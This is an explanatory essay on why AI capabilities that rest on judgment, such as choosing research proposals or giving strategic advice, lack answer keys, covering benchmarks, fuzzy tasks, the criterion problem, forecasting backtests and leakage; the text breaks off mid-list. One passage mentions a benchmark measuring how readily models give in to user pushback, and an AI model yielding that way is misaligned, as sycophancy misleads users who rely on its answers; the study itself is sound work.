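# Why some AI capabilities that depend on judgment have no answer key

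## What is ground truth, and which AI capabilities lack it?

In AI testing, ground truth is the correct answer or true outcome against which an evaluator scores a response. For a sum, it is the correct total, and for a weather forecast, it is the weather that occurred. Much valuable work has no ground truth that an evaluator can obtain in time. Someone choosing a research direction, or advising a company on whether to enter a new market, picks from several defensible options, and no rule or quick test identifies the best one. The ability to choose well in such cases is a judgment-heavy capability. Developers want their systems to have such capabilities, and customers want to know whether they do, but the usual tests rely on an answer key, a stored set of correct answers, which nobody can write for these tasks. Sometimes the outcome is years away, and sometimes experts disagree about what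 a good answer looks like, and these problems have different remedies.

### How a benchmark works

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the responses, so that any number of systems can be tested in the same way. FrontierMath, from the research organisation Epoch AI, consists of 338 hard mathematics problems, and the 43 hardest make up its Tier 4. Every problem has one definite answer, often a whole number. The system is allowed to reason at length and run code before submitting a small program that returns its answer. Under the rules in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), a right answer earns one point and a wrong or missing one earns zero, so the score is the percentage of problems answered correctly.

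Nearly all the labour goes into making the answer key. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of the FrontierMath Tier 4 problems, according to the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). Each spent some weeks on a piece of research and then compressed the result into a question that a program can mark. Marking then takes almost no work, however many systems are tested.

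*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a project that is marked without an answer key. The project, First Proof, asks AI systems to prove small results that mathematicians have found in their own research but not yet published. In its second round, thirty referees read 39 submissions, with two or three referees for each, and judged novelty and exposition as well as correctness. Their reviews give more information than a score of one or zero, but people have to repeat the process for every new system.

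To get from a score to a claim about a capability takes an argument. The key has to be right, the system must not have seen the answers beforehand, and the tasks have to resemble the work that the claim is about. Resemblance is where the argument tends to give way. In September 2026 OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of the company's new model, reported a score of 97.6% on Tier 4. At about the same time Adamczewski and Bloom gave the model 68 unsettled conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed or popularised, with a budget of $300 for each, and it resolved two. Tier 4 asks for short answers that some human already possesses. The Erdős set asks for complete formal proofs of things no human had proved, so a near-perfect score on Tier 4 supported very little about it. (The gap has since narrowed: the running list in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) had 17 of the 68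 solved by 29 October, counting solutions from anyone, human or AI.)

### Reliability and validity

Test designers distinguish reliability from validity. A measurement is reliable if repeated measurements agree, and valid if it measures what it was intended to measure.

Grading on FrontierMath was reliable but not valid in at least one case. A published sample problem contained a wording error, so the stored answer was for a slightly different question. According to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, several models had been answering the printed question correctly, with 281718171540. The grading program gave that answer zero because it didn't match the key, and would have done so on every rerun until the error was fixed.

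While testing its models, OpenAI found more mistakes in FrontierMath than expected. Epoch AI then had two AI models flag suspect problems, and mathematicians checked each flagged problem, according to 量子位. In the June 2026 update, Epoch AI addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12.

All of that could be fixed because the problems had true answers that a careful mathematician could find. A proxy can't be corrected this way. A proxy is something measurable that an evaluator scores in place of what she wants to know. Suppose a funder wants to know whether a model picks worthwhile research projects, and scores it by the citations those projects later collect. Two clerks counting citations will agree almost perfectly, but their agreement doesn't show that citations track worth. To check that, the funder would have to compare the counts with the true worth of each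 project, and if she knew that, she wouldn't need a proxy.

Hua, Na and colleagues (2026) argue in *Design and Report Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* that a higher benchmark score does not reliably indicate that a system can do the job better. They find this validity gap in coding, research and healthcare, and attribute it to test designs carried over from older language-processing tasks.

### What a proof checker leaves open

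Even in mathematics, the subject in which machines can check the most, no program checks whether a theorem was worth proving. An evaluator can check whether a proof is correct with Lean, a programming language in which a person or an AI system can write out a proof so that a small trusted program verifies every step. If Lean accepts the proof, the theorem holds. This works even for problems nobody has solved before, so the evaluator can have ground truth about correctness without an answer key.

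Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that catalogues Erdős problems, faced that question when he chose the 68 problems from the 652 that were then open. He looked for problems whose solution, if a human had produced it, would deserve a paper in a high-level journal and interest many people in the field. He calls the selection "a very personal and subjective judgement" and expects that any other mathematician would have chosen differently. Seven of the problems concern Sidon sets (sets of numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum), a favourite topic of both Erdős and Bloom. Bloom had earlier criticised people who treat solved Erdős problems as a measure of AI progress, because many of the ones AI systems had solved were obscure and needed only straightforward modifications of known techniques, though this didn't make the proofs any less correct.

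The checkable part also requires judgment. Lean verifies a proof of whatever statement it is given. An automatic pipeline had translated 18 of the conjectures into Lean, so Bloom read each translation himself to confirm that it meant the same thing as the original problem.

The same split appeared on a much larger scale in October 2026, when OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count complete Lean certificates for 42% of them, and for individual results they list significance and originality separately from the formal check. One of the OpenAI papers proves that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are distributed, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The proof passed Lean's check, and the formal statement is nine lines long. Under originality, they quote one verdict of "nothing much" and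 another from the mathematician Frank Calegari, who calls the theorem a very strong intermediate result that nobody imagined reaching without the full Riemann hypothesis. Both opinions may be fair, and there is no procedure for turning them into a mark.

### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Outside mathematics, a larger share of the work can't be checked. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) examines research on keeping AI systems to their intended goals. One of its examples of a hard-to-check task is steering a body of research, which means deciding which directions deserve effort and whether the research as a whole is broad enough.

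Another capability that lacks ground truth is combining pieces of evidence that are not independent. They imagine ten papers that each give some reassurance about a new AI system. Suppose each paper, taken alone, doubles the odds that the system is safe. A reader who treats the ten as independent multiplies the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, but if all ten rest on one shared assumption, the right multiplier could be close to 2. Every paper may be sound as far as it goes, and the reader can still end up far too confident, because nobody has a table showing how much the papers' possible errors overlap.

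Strategic advice also lacks ground truth. *Benchmarking Real Work*, a May 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, lists strategy documents and exploratory research as work that is poorly suited to automatic grading against a rubric (a written list of criteria, each scored separately) and hard for people to grade. Even programming partly lacks ground truth. A test suite shows whether a code change works today, but a reviewer also has to guess whether it will make the code hard to maintain next year.

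Bowkis and colleagues describe the difference with two terms from a 2024 essay by the alignment researcher Jan Leike. A crisp task, such as proving a mathematical result, has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on whether a response meets them. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree. Tasks fall on a spectrum between the two, and one that looks crisp can involve fuzzy decisions. For example, someone who tests a model for bad behaviour can automate the runs, but still has to decide which behaviours to look for and how to read an ambiguous transcript.

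A task can be called fuzzy because its criteria are hard to write down, even if the result is easy to judge. For example, almost anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, but hardly anyone could write down the criteria. Bowkis and colleagues worry about the fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is systematically wrong. They point to the luminiferous aether, a medium for light waves that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted without good evidence. *Benchmarking Real Work* instead calls a task fuzzy to the degree that it is hard to evaluate, either because the goal is unclear or because it is hard to check whether anyone has reached it. Recognizing a bus is hardly fuzzy by this definition, but research direction and strategy are fuzzy by both.

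*LLM verification* (Cunningham, 2025) distinguishes internal properties, for which the ground truth is human judgment, from external properties, for which the ground truth is in the world. Whether a joke is funny is an internal property, so asking enough people measures it directly. Whether a treatment works is external, so a poll of doctors is only a proxy, however closely they agree.

Cunningham adds that internal properties are easy to verify and external ones hard, but this seems too simple. His list of easy checks includes whether a sudoku solution is valid, which doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, and his list of hard ones includes the quality of an academic paper, which is largely a matter of opinion. Many tasks that require judgment also involve both kinds of property. For example, whether a proposed experiment will produce a clear result is a fact about the world, but people in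 the field partly decide whether that result would matter.

### The criterion problem

Psychologists faced this problem long before there were AI systems to test. To find out whether an employer's test predicts success in a job, a psychologist correlates applicants' scores with their later success. The hard part was finding a measure of success, called the criterion. In his 1949 book *Personnel Selection*, Robert L. Thorndike called the complete final goal of a selection or training programme the "ultimate criterion". For an air force choosing pilots, that might be everything that makes for a good flying career. No such measure is available when the test has to be validated, so psychologists use ones that are available sooner, such as training grades or a supervisor's rating.

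Austin and Villanova (1992) reviewed 75 years of this literature in *The Criterion Problem*. They describe criteria as measures that attempt to capture how people differ on multiple aspects of their behaviour at work. Much of the trouble comes from combining those aspects. If one clerk is fast and another is careful, giving each a single score requires somebody to decide how much speed a given amount of care is worth. *Criterion Theory and Development* (2018), a teaching module from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, raises the possibility that selecting people on a predictor could improve results in one part of an organisation and damage them in another.

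A vague criterion can also mislead people about the tests used to predict it. Personnel psychologists have long argued over whether general ability predicts performance better than specific abilities do. *Commenting on the “Great Debate”* attributes some of the apparent success of general-ability tests to coarse measures of performance, because the broadest predictor is the most likely to match some part of a poorly defined outcome. A broad AI benchmark could look useful for the same reason.

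Graduate school is probably the closest case to research judgment. *The criterion problem* (1980) examined how adequate a wide variety of indicators of graduate students' performance were as criteria. Universities had been training researchers for generations by then, but what should count as success was still an open question.

One way to handle a lack of ground truth is to define a capability as whatever its test measures. The National Academies' *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991) quotes the psychologist E. L. Thorndike's joke that "intelligence is the thing that psychologists test when they test intelligence".

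### Full marks on the tests that exist

For some years AI evaluators could put off the criterion problem because systems failed plenty of tests that had answer keys, but fewer such tests now remain. When Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, and Epoch AI wrote that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades. Fourteen months later, as 量子位 reported, each problem had been solved by at least one model, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning that scores were too close to the maximum to distinguish stronger systems from weaker ones.

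Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) had already called the old benchmark design obsolete, with its text-only questions, easy grading, and tasks that human experts can finish in a few hours. Greg Burnham, who wrote it, suggests testing AI on images, longer tasks and problems beyond any human expert, some of which can still be graded automatically. He also thinks evaluators should accept outputs that are hard to grade, and have them assessed in settings where people already judge one another's work. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, for instance, the official judges marked AI solutions by the criteria they used for the human contestants.

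Fuzzy tasks are underrepresented in AI test suites. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* compares this to searching under the streetlight, since a benchmark that has to run quickly and automatically can contain only clean, closed tasks. *Benchmarking Real Work* describes the same problem in more detail for HCAST, a suite of software tasks that evaluators use to estimate how long a job AI systems can handle. According to the post, long stretches of real software work contain many tasks that are hard to evaluate. Designers leave these out because they cannot grade them, so the long tasks in the suite are unusually clean.

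A second bias works in the same direction. Models do best on tasks where they can check their own progress, probably because such tasks also make good training material, and many benchmark tasks are of this type. If both points hold, benchmark scores overstate how well models handle long, messy assignments.

The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The post offers what it calls "anecdata", an impression that models do worse on tasks that people grade by hand, and doesn't estimate the size of the overstatement. It also acknowledges that longer tasks could include some of the fuzzy work. An agent with an ambitious research goal has to set priorities and ration its resources, even if the goal is clear enough to grade. But such a test is expensive to run, and its final score mixes the agent's judgment with everything else the agent did.

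## What are the separate reasons an answer can be missing?

Suppose a funder can afford ten of 100 research proposals and asks a model to choose them. She would struggle to find out whether it chose well, for at least four separate reasons. The results are years away, and she will never see what the other ninety projects would have produced. Experts disagree about what makes research good, and checking finished research is skilled, expensive work. A fifth reason an answer can be missing is that finding it would be dangerous. This seldom applies to research grants, but it is the main obstacle for some other tasks.

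Funders have already started to automate parts of this job. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's national research funder, plans to cut its processing times by at least half by 2031, partly through automation, according to Times Higher Education's *UKRI to accelerate research grant funding decisions* (2026). *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) describes how the Spanish foundation la Caixa uses language models to sort proposals. Two human experts briefly review the proposals that the model scores lowest, and the foundation rejects a proposal at that stage only if both experts also find it weak. A full review takes three detailed expert reports. The funder in the example goes further and leaves the whole choice to the model.

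### Five diagnostic questions

One way to tell the reasons apart is to imagine removing them one at a time.

An answer can be missing because the outcome hasn't happened yet. Waiting solves this for an election forecast, because on election night a single result scores every forecaster with almost no effort. The funder has to wait much longer. Even a human panel's decision, which she might use as a proxy, is slow. *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations* (2026) reports that major funding schemes now often take more than 18 months from start to finish. If the projects then run for three years, their results arrive about four and a half years after the applications, when nobody will still be using the model she wanted to test. Any influence on other researchers comes later still.

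Now suppose the funder could skip ahead twenty years. She finds that two of her ten projects changed their fields and that everyone has forgotten the other eight. Whether that is a good record depends on the ninety projects she turned down, which nobody carried out unless someone else paid for them. She lacks the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened if she had chosen differently. The test for this kind of missing answer is whether rerunning the same situation with the other choice would settle the question. Forecasts don't have this problem because one outcome scores all of them, but each option in a decision has its own outcome, and the funder sees only the outcomes of the projects she picked.

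Old records don't supply the missing answer either. A team at the Open University's Knowledge Media Institute (KMi) will simulate review panels using both funded and unfunded UKRI applications, to which it has "rare access", according to KMi's *SKM nets UKRI grant to put AI in the grant-review driving seat*. But an unfunded application can only show what the applicants planned to do, not what they would have found.

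Suppose the funder could also rerun those twenty years nine more times, backing a different ten projects each time, until she had results for all 100. She would still have to rank them. One project has produced a cheaper test for malaria, and another has settled an old argument about how galaxies form. If raters disagree about the order only because they read in a hurry, their average ranking will stabilize as she adds more raters. If some want cures and others want explanations, a thousand raters may be as divided as ten. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026) cites one study that found low agreement among reviewers of the same applications to the US National Institutes of Health, and another in which panel discussion did not make reviews of medical proposals more reliable. Low agreement by itself doesn't show whether the reviewers were making mistakes or applying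 different standards.

*Good Benchmarks* (2026), a guide for people who build AI tests, offers a rough check for this problem. Two experts read the task description, and each writes a program to verify solutions. If the task is well specified, any solution that passes one program also passes the other. The funder's task would fail this check if one expert counted patients treated and the other counted theories overturned. The guide tells builders to reject tasks with subjective grading, such as "make this game more fun".

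Suppose she also has an agreed standard, that the best project is the one whose main finding is true and helps the most patients. Somebody still has to check 100 findings, and repeating an experiment can cost as much as doing it the first time. If more money would settle the answer, the obstacle is the cost of checking. *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) describes a case where cost is the only obstacle, in which a model extracts one number from a particular table in each of a million PDF files. Every correct value is printed on a page, but a person checking it must open the file and find the table, which repeats the original task. At two minutes a file, that takes about 33,000 hours.

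Even a funder with money may struggle to find people to review proposals. Reviewers turn down nine out of ten requests from UKRI, according to a personal communication quoted in *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*. At that rate, getting three reports on each of 100 proposals would take about 3,000 requests.

The last reason an answer can be missing is that checking it could cause harm. If one of the 100 proposals involved testing whether an altered virus could spread between people, the most direct way to check a reviewer's estimate of the danger would be to release the virus. Bowkis and colleagues see the same obstacle with advanced AI, since developers cannot safely put a system where it could do serious harm and watch what it does. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (Griffin, 2026) calls such tasks "unsafe to verify".

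The funder would also get stuck if she removed the obstacles in a different order. With an agreed standard and an unlimited budget for checking, she would still have to wait for results, and then she would learn only about the ten projects she funded out of 100. The reasons overlap somewhat, though. If she could afford to fund all 100, she could pay to learn much of what she now can't know because she has no counterfactual.

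### Truths out of reach and questions without a single answer

Disagreement differs from the other reasons because there may be no single truth to find. *Mind2Web 2* (2025), a benchmark for AI agents that search the web, has separate rules for answers that depend on opinion and answers that are hard to verify. It avoids words such as "good" and "effective" when stating what counts as a correct answer. It also avoids asking for the "cheapest" item or a complete list unless there is a fixed set of sources to check against. A given laptop has a lowest price today, even if nobody can visit every shop to confirm it, but whether the laptop is good depends on who wants it and what for.

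Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, puts this distinction into mathematics. Let X be the input that a model sees and Y the output it is supposed to produce. H(Y) is the entropy of Y, a measure of how uncertain someone would be about the output before seeing the input. I(X;Y) is the mutual information, the part of that uncertainty which the input removes. Majumdar defines the reliability ceiling of a task as

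R* = I(X;Y) / H(Y)

and proves that no model that sees only X can exceed it, whatever its size. The shortfall then splits into two parts:

1 − R* = δᵣ + δᵤ

The first part, δᵣ, comes from missing information that someone could in principle supply, such as a document. The second, δᵤ, comes from matters with no fixed value, such as the reader's taste. Majumdar calls a task fully verifiable if both are zero, as in arithmetic and formal proofs. If only δᵣ is above zero, the task is "ideally verifiable", and further information could close the gap. Any task with δᵤ above zero is unverifiable.

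As an example with invented numbers, suppose the right verdict on a proposal is equally likely to be yes or no, which is one bit of uncertainty. The application resolves 0.5 bits, and the applicant's raw data would resolve another 0.3. The remaining 0.2 bits depend on whose idea of good research one adopts. The most that can be resolved from the application alone is then 0.5 bits, and extra information can raise that limit only to 0.8.

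Majumdar compares benchmarks on which the five best models score almost equally. In mathematics, where exact checkers exist, the top scores on these benchmarks are close to perfect. Most writing benchmarks have top scores well below the maximum, and nearly all of those also show similar scores among the top five models, which Majumdar takes as a sign of context that nobody could supply. That may be right, but the measure shows only how close the leading scores are, and noisy graders or a weakness shared by all the leading models could produce the same pattern.

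The ninety unfunded projects don't fit neatly on either side of the split. They aren't resolvable in Majumdar's sense, because nobody has their results to provide. But they aren't a matter of taste either, and most people would say that each project would have turned out some way or other if it had been funded. Advice can also belong partly to both sides. Majumdar lists medical diagnosis as ideally verifiable and open-ended advice as unverifiable, yet a patient deciding whether to have an operation needs to know both the survival rates and how much she would mind the side effects.

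### Eight capabilities, sorted by reason

The ratings in the table are rough. "Yes" marks a serious obstacle to scoring the capability, and "partly" marks one that applies in some cases or to some of the work.

| Capability | Delay | No counterfactual | Expert disagreement | Checking cost | Unsafe to observe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing ten of 100 research proposals | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Rarely |
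| Advising a company on entering a market | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| Forecasting an election | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Recommending a diet for a whole population | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | No |
| Judging whether a code change will be easy to maintain | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| Extracting numbers from a million PDFs | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Writing a funny joke | No | No | Yes | No | No |
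| Judging whether an advanced AI system is safe to release | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The diet and the market decision both take years to show results. Researchers can still observe both options for the diet by putting one group of people on it and another group on something else. The company either enters the market this year or stays out, so it can observe only the option it chooses.

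A whole capability may also be too broad to classify. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026), which tests how readily models give in when a user pushes an answer, treats the difficulty of verification as a property of the particular claim. In one example, a user insists that the Dane in a logic puzzle owns the dog. A single clue may rule that out, or the model may have to combine several. The difficulty is roughly the smallest number of clues needed to rule the claim out, so it can differ widely between two claims about the same puzzle.

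Some claims in grant review are also much easier to check than others. A reviewer may need only a minute to see that a budget doesn't add up, but may have no way to show that one sound proposal is more promising than another. *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations* tests models on claims that are easy to check. It plants known defects in real proposals and measures whether models detect them, so the experimenters have an answer key for the defects but not for the proposals' merit.

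The effort needed to check an answer also depends on the form of the work. Checking a formalised proof takes little effort with a program such as Lean, but Cunningham counts a human's proof in ordinary prose as laborious to verify.

### How other classifications divide the problem

The best-known list of conditions comes from the AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*. He argues that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and he breaks verifiability into five conditions:

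1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on what good solutions are.
2. Fast to verify: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Scalable to verify: a checker can handle many solutions at once.
4. Low noise: the result of the check follows the quality of the solution as closely as possible.
5. Continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem.

"Fast to verify" covers both how soon a result appears and how much work it takes to check. Two of Wei's examples fail it for different reasons. Someone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a moment, but learning whether it benefits a general population would take years, and hiring more researchers wouldn't make its long-term effects appear any sooner. Fact-checking every statement in an essay might take longer than writing it, but ten fact-checkers could divide the work. The difference may hardly matter for training, because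 a reward that comes too late is about as useless as one that takes too much work to produce. It matters more to someone planning a test, because it determines whether they need more time or more money.

Wei's condition of "objective truth" combines truth with agreement. Physicists once agreed that the luminiferous aether existed, which would have met the condition even though they were wrong. The question of who painted a picture has a true answer, but it fails the condition if art historians disagree about it.

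None of Wei's conditions covers being able to try the other option, and none covers danger. Continuous reward comes closest to the first, because in practice ranking many solutions to one problem often depends on trying each of them.

In *Verifiability*, Andrej Karpathy writes that for an AI system to practise a task, its environment has to be resettable (a new attempt can start), efficient (many attempts are possible) and rewardable (an automated process can score each attempt). A programming exercise meets all three conditions, but a funding round fails the first because nobody can reset it. The term "rewardable" covers most of the other obstacles without distinguishing between them. A score may be missing because the result is late, because the judges disagree or because people are afraid to check.

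*LLM’s Verification Problem* separates subjective tasks from those that take little effort to check and those that take almost as much effort to check as to do. It sets the subjective tasks aside to keep the problem tractable. It measures the effort of checking a task relative to the effort of doing it, so an easy task can still count as hard to verify, as translating a paragraph does for a bilingual reader. It has no separate category for delay, missing alternatives or danger.

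In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, David Demitri Africa (2026) distinguishes how easily people can verify a task's output from how fast feedback comes. These are two of the five properties he says determine how quickly AI will automate a research task. The others are how well specified the task is, how much training data exists and how many fields the work draws on. The last two concern how hard the task is to learn, and a task could do badly on both and still have a good answer key. Africa expects strategic judgment, such as deciding what a field should work on, to be the last thing AI automates. He also observes that the properties tend to occur together, which would help explain why people often treat "hard to verify" as one condition.

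Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* sorts research by how people evaluate it. They judge "number-go-up" research by whether a metric improved, and normal science by examining experiments, predictions and mathematics. Conceptual research has neither experiments nor formal methods to rely on, so people have to evaluate it mainly by thinking about it. Carlsmith thinks humanity has a much weaker record of reaching agreement in conceptual fields such as philosophy and futurism. This grouping makes sense for deciding what to automate first, but it combines questions that are open for different reasons. A prediction about 2040 can be checked in 2040, while some disputes in ethics have lasted more than two thousand years.

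## Can a judgment be scored before its outcome arrives?

A company choosing between two forecasting models needs evidence this month, even if the models forecast events that are years away. An evaluator can run a backtest, which tests the models on past events whose outcomes are available to her but not to the models. If no suitable past events exist, she can use a surrogate, an early measurement that predicts the later outcome. She can also ignore outcomes and check whether a model's forecasts contradict one another. Only the backtest scores forecasts against what really happened, so it comes closest to an ordinary benchmark.

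### Testing on the past

In a backtest, the evaluator picks a past date, gives the system only information from before it, and asks about events between that date and the present. Live forecasting tournaments instead ask about events whose outcomes are not yet known and wait for them to resolve, but the early results come mostly from short-term questions.

A forecast is a probability, so it needs a different scoring rule from an arithmetic problem. The usual rule is the Brier score, (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

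In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) produced backtest questions automatically. They froze a collection of news articles at a cutoff date and generated yes-or-no questions about what would happen next in politics, economics and business. The forecasting model read only articles published by the cutoff. A separate model, which never saw the forecasts, read later reports and recorded what had happened, and the researchers discarded any question it couldn't settle with high confidence. That left 5,120 questions for training and 500 for testing. They also tested on 293 questions people had written for the forecasting site Metaculus.

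They trained Qwen3-32B, an open-weight Chinese model with 32 billion parameters. It made four forecasts on each training question, and the training reinforced the reasoning behind those that scored above the average of the four. The table compares the trained model with its untrained version and with a model about seven times its size. Calibration error is the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened.

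| Model | Brier score, Metaculus | Calibration error, Metaculus | Brier score, generated questions | Calibration error, generated questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 0.247 | 0.218 | 0.243 | 0.173 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained | 0.179 | 0.104 | 0.198 | 0.060 |
| Qwen3-235B, untrained | 0.211 | 0.191 | 0.226 | 0.170 |

The untrained model did barely better than answering 50% every time. The improvement from training is probably real, because every training forecast dates from before February 2025 and every test forecast from that month or later. But the questions covered events only days or weeks ahead, and discarding those with unclear outcomes removed some of the ambiguity that makes real strategic questions hard.

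### How later knowledge gets in

A backtest works only if no information about the outcomes has reached the system, which is hard to ensure. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several kinds of leak, the most obvious being through training data. Developers publish a knowledge cutoff date for each model to warn users about stale answers, but the date doesn't guarantee that the model's training data contains nothing later. One version of OpenAI's GPT-4o gave its cutoff as October 2023 and had no record of a meeting between presidents Biden and Xi that year. When the researchers told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it described the meeting of 15 November. This isn't proof of a leak, since newspapers had discussed a possible visit in October and the model may have guessed the date. It is safest to ask only about events after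 a model's release, but few of those questions have been resolved when the model is new.

Many forecasting systems use search engines, which are another source of leaks. Some web pages carry the wrong date. Paleka and colleagues searched for the Japanese peace group Nihon Hidankyo among pages from January to September 2024, and got one dated 14 January that mentioned the group's Nobel Prize, which the committee announced in October. Even with accurate dates, a modern search engine probably ranks old pages by what people now find important. A search for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018 brings up the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only with the COVID-19 pandemic. Filtering out pages that mention later events doesn't undo this ranking. An older search method could avoid it, but would find less.

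The choice of questions can reveal the answers too. Paleka and colleagues imagine a time traveller from 2035 who already knows the answer to the question he asks, which is whether humans will discover alien life before 2040. The answer has to be yes, because in 2035 nobody could yet know that it was no. Similarly, "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100 years old?" was an open question in 2021, but a tester in 2025 could include it only because she had died, since she would have turned 100 in 2026. At least 3.8% of the questions in one published data set revealed their answers in this way, and at least 10% in another. Testers can avoid the problem by keeping only questions whose answers they could have confirmed by now, whatever those answers turned out to be.

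Writing the questions afterwards from news reports causes a different bias, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One such data set asks whether a body will turn up in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024, which hardly anyone would think to ask beforehand. Even weak classifiers could correctly answer more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions in that set. Paleka and colleagues have no proof that fixing these flaws would lower any published result, but they think the possibility makes such results hard to trust.

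Evaluators usually look for leakage by comparing a model's scores on events before and after its training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that this comparison can't establish whether leakage occurred. They scored five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so none of the models could have memorised an outcome. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier questions, which is the pattern that auditors take for leakage. This is probably because a model's knowledge becomes outdated, so even without leakage its forecasts get worse as events move further past the cutoff. Zhang and Stadie prove that an evaluator can't distinguish legitimate knowledge from leaked knowledge using forecasts and outcomes alone, however many questions are scored.

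A partial leak of the outcome can remove most of a forecast's measured error. Suppose a model would have given an event a 40% chance without the leak, and the event happened, for a Brier score of 0.36. If a partly remembered news story moves the forecast halfway to the outcome, to 70%, the score falls to 0.09, which removes three quarters of the error. In general, a leak that moves the forecast a fraction w of the way to the outcome removes a fraction w(2 − w) of the error the forecast would have had without it.

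Zhang and Stadie propose checking for leakage against an outside reference. If the evaluator knows when the training data ends, she can look for a sudden jump in error at that date, because error should rise gradually if no answers leaked. Or she can compare the model with another whose cutoff is too early for it to have seen any of the answers. These methods detected leaks that the researchers had planted in test models. Among leading models, they found one clear sign of leakage at a cutoff, and no significant leakage in five models whose before-and-after scores had looked suspicious, though small leaks could have gone undetected. So it may be worth auditing a suspicious backtest before discarding it.

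### Predicting which research idea wins

Forecasting the news is quite different from research taste, the ability to tell in advance which questions and experiments will prove worthwhile. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si et al., 2025) describes a backtest that comes much closer. A model reads descriptions of two ideas with the same goal, such as two ways of getting past a chatbot's safety training, and predicts which one did better on a set of benchmarks. Researchers had already tried both ideas, so both outcomes are known, unlike the outcome of a proposal that nobody funded.

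Wen and colleagues paired ideas from the same conference paper, so that both had been tested under the same conditions. The idea that did better on most of the benchmarks counted as the winner. They used 6,000 pairs for training and 1,585 for testing. Each test pair included at least one idea published after 1 June 2024, the training cutoff of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the model they used. Human annotators checked the test set over four rounds, and the share of wrong labels they found fell from 11% to 2.5%.

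Without special training, GPT-4.1 picked the winner 51.9% of the time, even with a tool that retrieved relevant older papers. After training on the past pairs, it reached 77%. Five experts in language processing, from a group of 25, also judged each of 45 test pairs. Their majority vote was right on 48.9% of the pairs, and the trained system was right on 64.4%. Counting only the best expert on each topic, chosen in hindsight, raises the experts' accuracy to 60%, two pairs behind the system.

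New methods usually win in the papers that introduce them, so a model might score well just by picking whichever idea seemed newer. To check this, Wen and colleagues split the test pairs by whether the newer idea had won, and found little difference in accuracy. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas didn't lead the system to pick them, though it slightly favoured ideas with longer descriptions.

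The cleanest test used ideas that had never appeared on the internet. Researchers in an earlier project had spent an average of more than 100 hours implementing each one. The system predicted 21 of 33 results correctly, or 63.6%. Leakage can't explain that score, but it might still be luck, since coin tosses would do at least as well about one time in twelve.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) takes a similar approach with results from public leaderboards, and finds that small trained models match or beat the leading general ones. It doesn't test whether researchers would do better work if such a model shortlisted their ideas. Both projects also measure only part of research taste, the ability to predict which method will score higher, and a method can win on every benchmark without mattering to anyone ten years later.

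### Early measurements in place of late ones

Medical researchers face a similar wait when they want to know whether a drug prolongs life. They often measure something that changes sooner, such as the size of a tumour, and treat it as a surrogate for survival.

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice stated a condition under which this is legitimate. Let W be the treatment, S the surrogate, Y the final outcome, and X whatever the researchers knew about each patient beforehand. The condition is

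W ⊥ Y | S, X

which means that among patients with the same S and X, knowing who got the treatment gives no further information about the outcome. Suppose a drug shrinks tumours but also damages the heart. Two patients with equally small tumours then have different prospects if only one of them took the drug, so tumour size fails the condition. It might still pass for another drug. *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* makes this point about medical markers in general, which can qualify as surrogates for one treatment and fail for another.

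Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early measurements into a single prediction of the outcome. They need two sets of data. One comes from the new experiment and records who got the treatment and what the early measurements were, but the final outcomes haven't happened yet. The other contains past cases, with early measurements and final outcomes but no record of the treatment. The surrogate index is the average outcome in past cases with given early measurements and background:

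μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x, past data]

The researchers calculate the index for everyone in the new experiment. If they assigned the treatment at random, the estimated effect on the final outcome is the average index in the treated group minus the average in the control group:

τ = E[μ(S, X) | W = 1] − E[μ(S, X) | W = 0]

This equals the true effect under three assumptions:

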